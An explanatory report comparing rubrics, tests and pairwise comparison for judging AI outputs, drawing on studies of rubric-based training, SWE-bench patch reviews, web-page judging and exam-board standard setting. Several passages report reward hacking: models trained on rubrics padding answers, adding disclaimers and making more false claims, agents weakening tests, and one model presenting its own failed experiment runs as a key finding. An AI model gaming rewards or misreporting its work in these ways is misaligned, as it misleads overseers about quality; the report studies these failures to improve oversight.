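A stronger verifier did not solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model in medicine with the strong verifier, then had the three panel models compare its answers with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not.

| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Original model | Trained model |
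|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The "rubric-free" judges also had criteria. Their instructions listed the first five qualities in the table, and they were told to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. The experiment therefore compares a detailed rubric for each question with a general rubric for all questions, and the general one was bound to penalise padding. The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, because accuracy matters in medical advice under any standard.

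The proposed cause is that the rubrics mostly reward what an answer includes. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% rewarded the absence of errors or other faults. An expert who can list the facts a good answer should contain still can't list every way an answer might mislead.

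The trained model's behaviour fits this explanation. The share of presence criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its result on the absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The share of safety-disclaimer criteria it met rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, although the judges' safety rating fell slightly. The number of false claims also rose as answers met more presence criteria, but the proportion of claims that were false showed no such link, so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims.

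All this evidence is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on rebalanced rubrics, ran each configuration only once, and say that they have not established a cause. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, removing the criteria about pitfalls left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%, which suggests that a simple fix may fail. They think the model-written pitfalls may have been too vague to matter. HealthBench might also have been unable to detect a difference, since 76.1% of its weight rewards presence.

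HealthBench's balance also weakens the case for rubric rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues ran both kinds of judge on HealthBench questions. Training raised the model's rubric score from 0.212 to 0.308, a relative gain of 45%, but lowered its overall rating without the rubric from 4.64 to 4.41. That fall was much smaller than the one on the training questions. Even so, a large gain on HealthBench, such as the 31% in *Rubrics as Rewards*, doesn't by itself prove that the answers improved.

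Checklists had a similar gap. In early trials, Viswanathan and colleagues found that their model sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer, so they added a requirement to every checklist that the response be direct and contain no unnecessary material.

### The older record of preference rewards

Most of the historical evidence of reward hacking in language models concerns preference-based rewards. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained models against learned reward models and tracked a separate "gold" measure of quality, which rose and then fell as training continued. This pattern is now known as overoptimisation. Yang, Guo and colleagues found the same pattern with rubrics in *Rubric Dropout* (2026). On hard HealthBench questions, an independent judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to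 72%.

Length is the best-known distortion. Gunjal and colleagues cite earlier research in which preference-based reward models relied on length, formatting and annotators' biases. The lawyers' choices in JudgmentBench shifted when the length difference was reversed, and an assertive tone affects a model's comparisons more than the scores it gives answers separately. A reward model trained on such choices will reward length or assertiveness even where it adds nothing. Rubrics can also lead to long answers, because they reward each extra item an answer covers.

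Training on approval can also make errors harder for people to notice, because the model loses reward only for errors that the judge catches.

### Remedies from 2026

*Rubric Dropout* removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion is then no longer rewarded at every step. If three criteria ask for nearly the same thing, dropping each independently half the time removes all three only 12.5% of the time, so a second version drops similar criteria together.

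Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In the science experiment with the largest model, the independent judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak under ordinary training and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Over the last third of training, the dropout runs scored 7 points higher in science and 2 points higher in medicine. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have helped more, since it reached 67.5% in science, while the dropout run averaged 57.4% late in training. Dropout also can't add criteria that the rubric lacks.

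*RubricArmor* looks for missing criteria before training starts. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but is still poor, and a separate judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric so that the bad answer fails. In one example, the original rubric required only the capital of France, so an answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia earned full marks. After up to seven rounds, the rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, against 74.0% for the best rival method. They also gave the best training results in 13 of 15 settings, which matters more because, as the checklist study showed, accuracy on fixed pairs can be misleading. The method can find only defects that the first model produces and the judge recognises.

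MetaRubric addresses unearned credit during training. The judge scores each criterion on three things: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts, so an answer that scores 1, 0 and 0.5 earns nothing for that criterion. The method also rewords unclear criteria as training proceeds. Fan and Yoon report that it beat an unchanging judge by 6 to 20 points on a medical question-answering test and by about 3 points on hard HealthBench questions. They changed several things at once, so the gains don't show how much the stricter scoring contributed.

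Developers also need to know when to stop training. The independent judge in *Rubric Dropout* cost 20 times as much as the training judge, so the team used it only every 20 steps. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the developer compares how likely it is to write them with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the model learns the rubric. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. With the strong verifier, it kept narrowing until training ended, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model. The check shows whether a model is still learning the rubric, but developers need a judge who isn't using the rubric to find out what it omits.

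## Does the answer change for code and reasoning?

The answer partly changes, because tests and checks on individual steps can replace some of the judging of code and reasoning. Evaluators still need criteria for requirements that no test covers, and comparison still helps them choose among outputs that pass the tests.

An overseer can check a program by running it, which isn't possible with an essay. One wrong sign in a calculation can also make every later line worthless, whereas a weak paragraph makes an essay only slightly worse. Even a careful reader may miss a fault in a program if it appears only with certain inputs.

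### Two programs with the same fault

Suppose a shop wants a program that calculates each product's average customer rating. Program A is short and clear, and Program B does the same job in twice as many lines. Both divide the sum of a product's ratings by the number of ratings, so both crash when a product has no ratings.

If judges prefer A in 8 of 10 comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model places A 1.39 above B. The crash doesn't affect this difference because it makes both programs worse by the same amount, so it cancels out, just as a judge's severity does. Adding judges would not help, because even if all of them noticed the crash, they could only answer "A" or "B".

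A rubric might have criteria for correct averages, proper rounding and readability. Program A could get full marks on all three. A fourth criterion about products with no ratings would catch the fault, but only if the rubric's author thought of that case. With a broader criterion, such as "handles unusual data", the judge would have to think of it.

A test also has to include a product with no ratings. If 1 product in 1,000 has none and the tester tries 50 at random, the chance of including one is about 5%. But a test requires less foresight than a criterion, because the tester only has to supply the right input, without predicting what will go wrong. The crash will be obvious.

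Shared faults are a particular risk when the same model writes both programs, because a model that misses a case once may well miss it again.

### What passing the tests leaves out

Tests miss more than rare inputs. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared test results with manual review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote code that passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's attempts and judged that none was ready to merge into the project's main code.

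METR calls this review "holistic", but the reviewers used a checklist of five faults: incorrect core functionality, inadequate tests, poor documentation, formatting errors and other code quality problems. An attempt passed only if it had none of them. The study therefore compared tests against a strict rubric, not an overall impression.

Only four of the 15 attempts had passed the developers' tests. Of those four, one had a fault in its core functionality, three had poor documentation, and none included adequate tests of its own. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original tasks took on average. Four attempts are too few to estimate how common each fault is, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects themselves.

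METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a larger study with better-qualified judges. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, scores each patch, or proposed code change, by running tests. Four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after METR adjusted for how strict the maintainers were.

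For the adjustment, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. With only 47 patches, the true rate for human work could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put that model's adjusted score between 42% and 62%. METR's error margins leave out this uncertainty, so "about half" is a rough figure.

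On average, the maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable, so many of their rejections probably concerned final details. Yes-or-no verdicts depend heavily on where each judge draws the line. But when METR counted every patch rated above 80% as a success, the models still scored only about half of what the tests implied.

Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the reasons for rejection showed progress. Many of Opus 4's patches fell short only on code quality, whereas the older model's had failed the tests. The models had one attempt each and no feedback, and the newest dated from autumn 2025, so the figures do not describe current models.

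Failing these tests was strong evidence against a patch, even though passing them was only weak evidence that it was ready to use. The maintainers also looked at failed patches for 27 of the problems and found a valid patch for only one of those problems.

### Checklists written from the code

A rubric can cover some of what tests miss, if its author knows the project. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent explore a project's code and write a checklist for each problem in SWE-bench Verified. The criteria covered the scope of the change, the stated requirements, cheating (such as weakening existing tests) and how the program should behave when it runs. Each criterion had a weight from 1 to 3. A second model read each patch and passed or failed it on every criterion, without running the code.

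Two small open models each wrote 16 patches per problem, and each judging method picked one of them. The table shows how often the chosen patch passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| By tests that an AI agent wrote | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| By similarity to an AI agent's own solution | 35.0% | 49.6% |
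| By one overall score per patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| By the agent's checklist | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| By the hidden tests themselves | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The checklists closed 56% to 63% of the gap between random and perfect choice, and the AI-written tests closed 36% to 38%. This shows that good tests are hard to write, not that checklists are better than tests in general, because the right answers themselves came from hidden tests. Combining the checklists with the AI-written tests worked better than using either alone.

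Knowledge of the project accounted for part of the gain. When the same model wrote checklists from the problem description alone, the success rate fell by 1.4 points for the other model's patches and by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B's, which put the latter slightly below the rate for a plain overall score. Without access to the code, a typical criterion was whether the patch changed the right part of the program, while an agent that had inspected the code could name the file and class.

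Checklist criteria can also be too specific. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 review the criteria failed by patches that passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7 on the checklist. It labelled 54% of these criteria as useful, mostly because they pointed to an unfixed root cause or an overlooked case, and 46% as redundant, too prescriptive or otherwise mistaken. GPT-5 had also graded the patches, so a human check might give a different split. The developers' own patches earned only 82% of the available points on average, which suggests that some criteria required one particular solution when others would also work.

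OpenAI argued in February 2026 that flawed tests and contamination limit the benchmark's use for measuring progress, according to *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog. Contamination means that models may have seen the problems in training. It matters less here than the flawed tests, because every method chose from the same patches and the tests determined which choices counted as right. The main experiment also had no judge that compared patches directly.

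### Comparing web pages

*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested comparative judgment on 654 pairs of web pages, each pair built by AI models for the same request. Two experts tried out the pages and chose the better of each pair or called a tie. Seventeen language models judged the pages from their code, plus a screenshot if the model could read images.

Every model matched the experts more often when it saw both pages together than when it scored each page separately, with gains of 5 to 16 percentage points. The best model, GPT-4.1, matched them on 70.3% of pairs when comparing pages and 60.9% when scoring them separately. Human judges reached 84.6%.

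This result only partly supports comparative judgment. In the main comparison test, the judge scored both pages side by side on the same criteria, and the page with the higher total won. The result supports scoring two outputs together, much as people did in the translation study when they marked errors with both versions in view. The test also favours methods that compare pairs, because the experts gave their verdicts by choosing between two pages.

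A further test varied both the scoring method and whether judges saw one page or two. When judges saw both pages, choosing the better one worked about as well as scoring them on a 5-point scale or a yes/no checklist. This is surprising because the experts had used the same checklists to reach their own verdicts. When judges saw one page at a time, the checklist did much better than the 5-point scale. Criteria seem to help model judges most when they have nothing to compare the output with.

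Checklists made a bigger difference to people. Two annotators agreed on 65% of pairs without a checklist and on 92% with one. But when Li and colleagues left out ties, agreement was 91.3% without a checklist and 95.5% with one. The annotators had rarely picked opposite winners. The checklist mainly helped them agree on whether there was a difference worth counting. (The two conditions used different numbers of pairs, 100 and 50, so the size of the gain is approximate.)

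Judges can also miss broken features when they only read a page's code. The team wrote 502 small tasks, such as using a particular feature of a page, and asked judges whether each could be done. GPT-4.1, which read the code, missed only 10% of the features that worked, but 28% of the features it approved were broken. An AI agent that clicked through the pages missed 30% of the working features, often because it had trouble using the page, but only 18% of the features it approved were broken. Each judge was right about 75% of the time. The agent is therefore the better choice for an overseer who wants to avoid approving broken features, though someone should recheck what it rejects.

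Both kinds of judge could also read a requirement too literally. One checklist required a rating row for "Demonstration", and the page had a row labelled "Presentation" that served the same function. A person accepted it, but both AI judges rejected it despite instructions to accept equivalent features.

### Right answers and sound steps

In reasoning, the better-written solution can be wrong. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether judges can assess correctness rather than style. It pairs answers to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so their style is similar, but only one is correct.

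GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, chose correctly about 75% of the time. Both models are now old, so these scores are weak evidence of how well today's models judge. But they still show a contrast with school essays, which models no stronger than GPT-4o compared fairly well. It takes less knowledge to tell which essay is more fluent than to tell which proof is valid.

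JudgeBench also makes the task easier in one respect, because exactly one answer in each pair is correct. A judge who finds an error in one can safely choose the other. An overseer with two solutions to a new problem can't rely on this, because both may contain the same error.

The alternative is to grade each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had people label the individual steps of solutions to competition mathematics problems, then trained a reward model to predict whether each step was correct. They trained a second reward model on whether the final answer was correct. They then used each model to pick one of 1,860 solutions to each problem. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the model trained on final answers. Choosing the most common answer was right 69.6% of the time.

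The step-based reward model multiplies the probabilities that each step is correct, which suits work that one error can ruin. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, of which 19 have a 99% chance of being correct and one has a 5% chance. The average is high, at 94%, but the product is only 4%. Most rubrics add up points, so they behave like the average.

Bad reasoning can also lead to a correct final answer. In 2022, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind found that training on final answers alone gave about as many right answers on school-level word problems as training on steps. To get sound reasoning as well, they needed feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated such feedback.

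Both studies support finer criteria over a single score, but neither had judges compare two whole solutions, so they don't show that grading steps beats comparison. Grading steps has a clear advantage over most rubrics because the question "does this follow from what came before?" applies to any solution, so nobody has to predict the error. It works less well for omissions, because a proof that leaves out a case may contain only valid steps.

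### Research work

AI research combines code, reasoning and writing, and rubrics for it can become very large. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The rubrics, which the team developed with the papers' authors, contain 8,316 yes/no criteria, or about 416 per paper. Each rubric is a tree that divides a paper's main results into smaller parts until each part is small enough to pass or fail. The score for a branch is the weighted average of the parts below it.

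Some of the lowest-level criteria cover whether the agent wrote the necessary code, others whether the code ran, and others whether the results match the paper's. An overseer can therefore see whether an agent wrote plausible code that never worked. Choosing between two attempts would not show this if both had stopped at the same point. But such rubrics need experts who already know what the research found, so nobody can write the criteria about matching results in advance for new research.

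Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, graded models against what it expects of its own staff. In the first round, in October, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The score is the share of rubric items met, and 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. They still count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of that work if an employee had submitted it. The rubric items that a model meets may also be the easy ones, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that a person has only 35% of the work left to do.

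In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A judge who read only the write-up might have found it interesting, because catching the error required looking at the runs. Fable 5.1's main fault in another task was easier to see. Its chart was cluttered, and anyone who saw it next to the simple one by Epoch's designer could tell which was better.

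Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the staff standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. Leading the index therefore did not guarantee acceptable work, at least on tasks that reflect one organisation's needs.

Comparing the six models' work with each other could have shown which model did best, but not that even the best work fell short of the standard. Epoch also used the standard to judge when it could check less closely. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

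### When the judge knows less than the system

Tests suit anything a machine can check, such as whether a program gives the right output or a calculation adds up. Rubric criteria suit known requirements that a test can't easily cover, such as documentation or a change's effect on the rest of a project. Faults that invalidate the work should count as automatic failures instead of lost points. Comparison suits the remaining judgments, such as which of two working programs is easier to maintain or which chart is clearer.

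This division assumes that the judge can recognise a fault. A judge who cannot may choose the more convincing answer, and pooling judgments makes that mistake more likely. Pooling helped in JudgmentBench because each lawyer's choice was right more often than not. If a persuasive error reduces each judge's chance of being right to 40%, the majority of 17 independent judges will be right only about 20% of the time. The judges will also agree more often as the error becomes more persuasive, so high reliability does not show that they are right.

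Criteria can help by passing on an expert's knowledge. In the RAND study, specialists' lists of required points made a weak autograder much more accurate on biology answers. A person who could not have written the list may still be able to apply it. This approach stops working when the system knows more than the experts, because they can't list the requirements of an answer they don't yet understand.

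The overseer then has to rely on claims that are easier to check than to produce. A judge can run a program they could not have written on new inputs, or open a source they could not have found and look for the quoted figure. Software can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, even if no person follows the argument. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, which takes much less expertise than finding the proof but is easy to get wrong.

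Much research has no such check. In those cases, an overseer can ask the system to break its argument into steps that a person can follow, and treat any step that nobody can check as unverified, even if the whole argument looks better than the alternative.

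## How can an overseer get a pass mark and reasons as well as a ranking?

An overseer can get a pass mark as well as a ranking by adding pieces of known quality to a set of comparisons, and can get reasons by asking judges to write them down where a decision depends on them. Comparison alone gives only a ranking. A rubric also gives a total score and reasons, but someone still has to justify a pass mark of, say, 70%, and the criteria may leave out what matters most. Epoch AI, for example, counted an average score of 65% as a failure.

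### How exam boards carry a standard from year to year

Exam boards have to set pass marks afresh every year, because each new paper is a little harder or easier than the last. Ofqual's *Maintaining standards in summer 2019* explains that senior examiners can recognise the broad standard of a grade but struggle to say which of two adjacent marks represents it better. One reason is that similar performance tends to look better on an easier paper.

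Statistics can replace some of that judgment. While England was reforming its GCSEs and A levels, exam boards gave more weight to pupils' earlier results than to examiners' opinions. But when boards base a grade boundary on earlier results, they can't easily show that a whole year group has improved. An overseer who passes the best 70% of every batch has the same problem. Ofqual therefore looked for ways to detect real changes in performance, and *Improving awarding* reports its pilots of comparative judgment from 2018 and 2019.

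Judges link two years' exams by comparing scripts from the new exam with scripts from the earlier one, which puts both sets on one scale. Suppose last year's boundary was 60 marks, and last year's scripts with 60 marks average 0.2 on that scale. If this year's scripts with 56 marks also average 0.2, equally good work has earned fewer marks this year, so the boundary moves down to 56.

The exam board OCR tried this approach in 20 exercises, described in *A summary of OCR's pilots of the use of Comparative Judgement* (Benton, Gill and colleagues, 2022). In autumn 2020, when the usual statistics were not available, OCR used comparison as its main evidence for grade boundaries in GCSE English Language and in A levels in English Literature and Psychology. This was probably the first such use, according to Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *Exam board uses comparative judgement to help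 set GCSE grade boundaries*. OCR ran a separate exercise for every paper, as Benton (2025) notes in *Is one comparative judgement exercise for one exam paper sufficient to set*. Similarly, an overseer with anchors for market reports should be cautious about assuming that they also set the standard for legal memos.

AQA has used comparative judgment to confirm that grade boundaries in two sessions of GCSE English Language were at similar standards, but it doesn't consider the method a viable replacement for marking. These positions are compatible because a boundary depends on the average over many scripts, where individual errors largely cancel out, whereas a candidate's grade depends on one script.

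Anchors can also fix a standard within one session. For each question in Ofqual's history study, the principal examiner chose six or seven anchors from 100 answers. Holmes and colleagues wanted anchors that were easy to evaluate, roughly evenly spaced in quality, and about equally good in every respect. An answer with brilliant analysis and poor knowledge makes a bad anchor, because judges will disagree about where it belongs. When the anchors later appeared among the other answers in the online comparisons, the judges ranked them in the principal examiner's order for all three questions. This result is less impressive because the judges had discussed the same anchors one by one in training.

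Someone still has to decide where in the ranking the pass mark falls. Holmes and colleagues suggest that examiners could set grades much as they do now, by reading answers from the relevant part of the rank order and considering what proportion of candidates would get each grade. For AI reports, experts could similarly identify real reports that were just good enough to use and others that fell just short. Including those reports in every later batch keeps the standard fixed, even if every new report is better than the old ones.

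### Scoring against benchmark texts

Judges can also compare new pieces only with anchors. Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing*, tested this method, which they call benchmark rating. Fourteen education students judged 183 descriptions of a school by Belgian primary-school pupils. Two of the students scored each text by comparing it with five benchmark texts, which had fixed scores from 70 to 130 and notes on their strengths and weaknesses. The other twelve compared texts in pairs, six after half an hour of training and six without training.

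Reliability was 0.84 for one benchmark rater's scores and 0.91 for the two raters' average. With 15 judgments per text, comparison had a scale separation reliability (SSR) of 0.82 for the trained judges and 0.79 for the untrained ones. Each person worked for about 4 hours, so benchmark rating took about 8 hours in total and each set of comparisons took about 24 hours. The benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the trained judges' comparisons and at 0.81 with the untrained judges'.

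Benchmark rating therefore seems to take much less effort, though two raters are a small sample and another pair might agree less. Bouwer and colleagues also standardised each rater's scores before calculating reliability, which removed any difference in severity. Standardising is reasonable for ranking, but a severe rater would fail more texts than a lenient one at a fixed pass mark.

A more important result for pass marks is that both methods give each benchmark text a position among the pupils' texts, because the comparisons also included the benchmarks.

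| Benchmark text | Fixed score | Percentile in benchmark rating | Score from comparisons | Percentile in comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 130 | 100 | 121 | 93 |
| High | 115 | 90 | 111 | 76 |
| Average | 100 | 40 | 98 | 43 |
| Low | 85 | 14 | 94 | 33 |
| Lowest | 70 | 5 | 74 | 5 |

Benchmark rating and comparison ordered the texts similarly, but if a school had used the "low" benchmark as its pass mark, 14% of the texts would have failed under benchmark rating and 33% under comparison.

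Part of the difference comes from the raters' tendency to give scores near the middle of the scale, which left few texts below 85. Error in the benchmark's own position may explain another part. With an SSR of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 15, a typical comparison score has an error of about 6 points, and only 4 points separate the "low" benchmark from the "average" one. An anchor that defines a pass mark should appear in many more comparisons than an ordinary piece, because an error in its position affects every decision near that mark.

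Bouwer and colleagues recommend a two-stage process that other researchers had proposed. Judges first compare a sample of texts in pairs, and the results are used to choose benchmarks and calibrate their scores. Individual raters then score all later texts against those benchmarks. The first stage takes time and expertise, and the benchmarks suit only one task and genre, so the process is worthwhile when many similar outputs still need scoring.

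### Ranking as a way to train markers

OCR also proposed using comparison to teach examiners a standard. In *Investigating a new method for standardising essay marking using levels-based mark schemes*, Greatorex, Sutch and colleagues (2019) tested the idea with ten examiners and two AS history questions. Normally, examiners practise with the mark scheme on sample essays and get feedback from the principal examiner. In the new procedure, they ranked the sample essays from best to worst before learning what marks to give them. A brief description of good work replaced the mark scheme's descriptions of each level. Every examiner went through both procedures and marked 50 essays after each.

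The examiners' marks differed from the principal examiner's by an average of 4.33 out of 50 after the ranking procedure and 3.78 after the normal one. Nine of the ten examiners found ranking slower, partly because they had to reread essays. Ranking did produce slightly closer agreement among examiners at the top of the range on one question and at the bottom on the other.

The examiners also agreed with each other a little less after ranking, but the difference was not statistically significant once Greatorex and colleagues adjusted for the spread of marks. Ranking seems to have given the examiners a shared standard that was further from the one they were supposed to learn. Marks were no more reliable for essays close in quality to one of the ten ranked examples than for other essays. However, the examiners already knew the normal procedure, and the new one changed the mark scheme as well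 as the training, so ranking may not be the only cause of the worse results.

An overseer who gives judges a set of anchors should therefore check that the judges apply the intended standard. One way is to include a few reports that experts have already passed or failed and see whether the judges reach the same verdicts.

### Audit and appeal

When a marker annotates a script, an auditor can see from the notes where the marks came from. Holmes and colleagues accept that a holistic choice is harder to audit. Judges could justify every comparison in writing, but someone would then have to collate a very large number of statements. It would be less work for judges to annotate a diagram, as examiners did in the part of the study where they sorted paper copies. They had a sticker for each answer, printed with the diagram of good historical analysis, and software could record similar notes.

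Holmes and colleagues also argue that comparison reduces the need for appeals, because a result based on many judgments by many judges is "highly defensible" and contains no individual's mark to challenge. This addresses the concern of a candidate who suspects a careless or harsh examiner, but not of one who believes the judges as a group penalised something irrelevant, such as an unusual dialect, because the judges' agreement is then part of the complaint. The result also gives no guidance on what to improve.

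An overseer can use misfit statistics to choose some of the answers to check. Holmes and colleagues suggest sending answers with unusually inconsistent results to senior examiners, who would place them in the rank order themselves. This catches answers that judges disagreed about, but not those that every judge misread in the same way.

Comparison makes one kind of appeal simple, because an auditor can repeat the decisive comparisons with a fresh panel. Suppose a developer disputes the failure of a report that lost to a just-acceptable anchor. Ten new judges, who don't know about the dispute, compare the two. If at least eight choose the anchor, that supports the decision, because it would happen only about 5% of the time if the two were equally good. If each judge also writes a sentence explaining the choice, the developer gets some reasons too.

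### Are criterion scores the real reasons?

A rubric record helps an appeal only if the marker used the criteria to reach the verdict. A marker may settle on a mark first and then find criteria to support it, as one GCSE examiner admitted to doing. The entries will look the same either way, so an auditor needs a test that doesn't rely on the marker's own account.

One way to test the reason given for a score is to change the work. If a report got 2 out of 5 for evidence because its figures had no sources, the auditor can add the sources, change nothing else, and give the new version to other judges. The evidence score should rise and the other scores should stay about the same. If readability rises by as much, a halo effect is likely. If nothing changes, missing sources were not the reason for the low score. The *MetaRubric* experiment with deleted content showed that some autograders fail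 this kind of test.

Another test checks whether a judge's criterion scores can explain that judge's overall choices. Suppose a rubric gives evidence a weight of w and readability a weight of 1 − w. The judge prefers Report A to Report B, although A scores 1 point higher on evidence and 2 points lower on readability. The totals match this choice only if w > 2(1 − w), so evidence must carry more than two-thirds of the weight. The same judge prefers Report D to Report C, although C scores 2 points higher on evidence and 1 point lower on readability. The totals match this choice only if 2w < 1 − w, so evidence must carry less than one-third of the weight. No single value of w fits both choices, so the weighted scores can't explain them.

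No fixed weights satisfy both conditions, so the weighted total cannot be the reason for both choices. The judge may have been inconsistent, responded to something outside the rubric, or combined the criteria in some way other than adding them up.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (November 2026) uses people's choices in this way to narrow down the weights that a rubric leaves open. It tests the approach on 80 evaluators, with up to eight choices from each. The method can detect contradictions like the one above, but according to the paper, weights that pass this test still need a separate check against new verdicts.

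In the paper's second dataset, the overall choice conflicted with the criteria in only 0.9% of the pairs where the criteria favoured one output under any weighting. This agreement is weaker support for the criteria if the same people gave both the criterion scores and the overall choice, because they may have picked a favourite first and then scored it to match.

Neither test shows what went on in a judge's mind. But if fixing a stated fault reliably changes the verdict, a developer can act on the reason, even if the judge noticed the fault only after deciding.

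### Criteria as a guide for comparison

The simplest way to combine the methods is to give judges the criteria and have them compare outputs. Yang and colleagues suggest that rubrics could serve as "scaffolding" for comparison, though their trial with lawyers didn't test this. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to it. Its dataset contains 6,423 pairs of chatbot responses in 47 language varieties, and native speakers graded each response from 1 to 5 for qualities such as fluency and tone. Eight models then graded held-out responses, either one at a time or in pairs. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1. Macro-F1 measures how well its grades matched people's, giving each of the five grades equal weight, and a perfect score is 100.

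| What GPT-4.1 saw | Macro-F1 | Same winner, or tie, as people |
|---|---|---|
| One response, no rubric | 22.3 | 38.7% |
| One response and a rubric | 32.2 | 41.7% |
| One response, a rubric and three graded examples | 33.8 | 44.0% |
| Two responses, no rubric | 37.4 | 57.0% |
| Two responses and a rubric | 38.5 | 59.2% |

Across the eight models, a rubric added an average of 4.3 points to macro-F1 when the judge saw one response and about 1 point when it saw two. The models seem to need a reference point, and either a rubric or a second response can supply one. The graded examples also gave the models something to compare against, but a second response to the same prompt helped more, even though nobody had graded it.

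This design is useful because the judge still grades each response, and an overseer can compare that grade with a pass mark. However, the human annotators also saw the two responses together, so the test favours judges that did the same. Even the best judge in the table disagrees with people about the winner in four cases out of ten, which is too often for its verdicts to settle individual decisions.

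### Criteria drawn from comparisons

Comparisons can also show what a rubric has missed. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the question is how to test for carbon dioxide and the rubric awards 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. Two answers say so and get full marks, although one adds an irrelevant detail about solubility and the other adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. A judge who sees both answers can describe this difference and turn it into a new criterion.

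OnlineRubrics extends the rubric for each prompt during training. At each step, it pairs eight answers from the model in training with eight from an earlier version. Another model, o3-mini, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and writes weighted criteria for them. OnlineRubrics then removes duplicates, adds about eight criteria to the prompt's rubric, and uses the longer rubric to calculate the reward.

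Rezaei and colleagues justify this with a bound. If true quality is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric includes only some of them, the error in the average training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Finding a missing criterion lowers the bound. The argument assumes that the new criterion is part of true quality, and the limewater example shows why it might not be. Sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion that rewarded the claim about carbon dioxide would reward an error.

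The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on general questions with several kinds of rubric.

| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Plus criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Plus criteria drawn from comparisons | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

The 8.6-point gain on AlpacaEval shrinks to 2.4 after adjusting for length, so much of it probably came from longer answers. The test was also not quite fair to the criteria drawn from single answers, because those answers came from the original model, whereas the comparisons included the model in training and could reveal habits it had just picked up. The Arena-Hard result still suggests that comparisons produce useful criteria. People could use the same approach without training a model, by comparing a sample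 of reports, writing down why each winner won, and adding the reasons that recur to the rubric.

### Comparisons combined with scores

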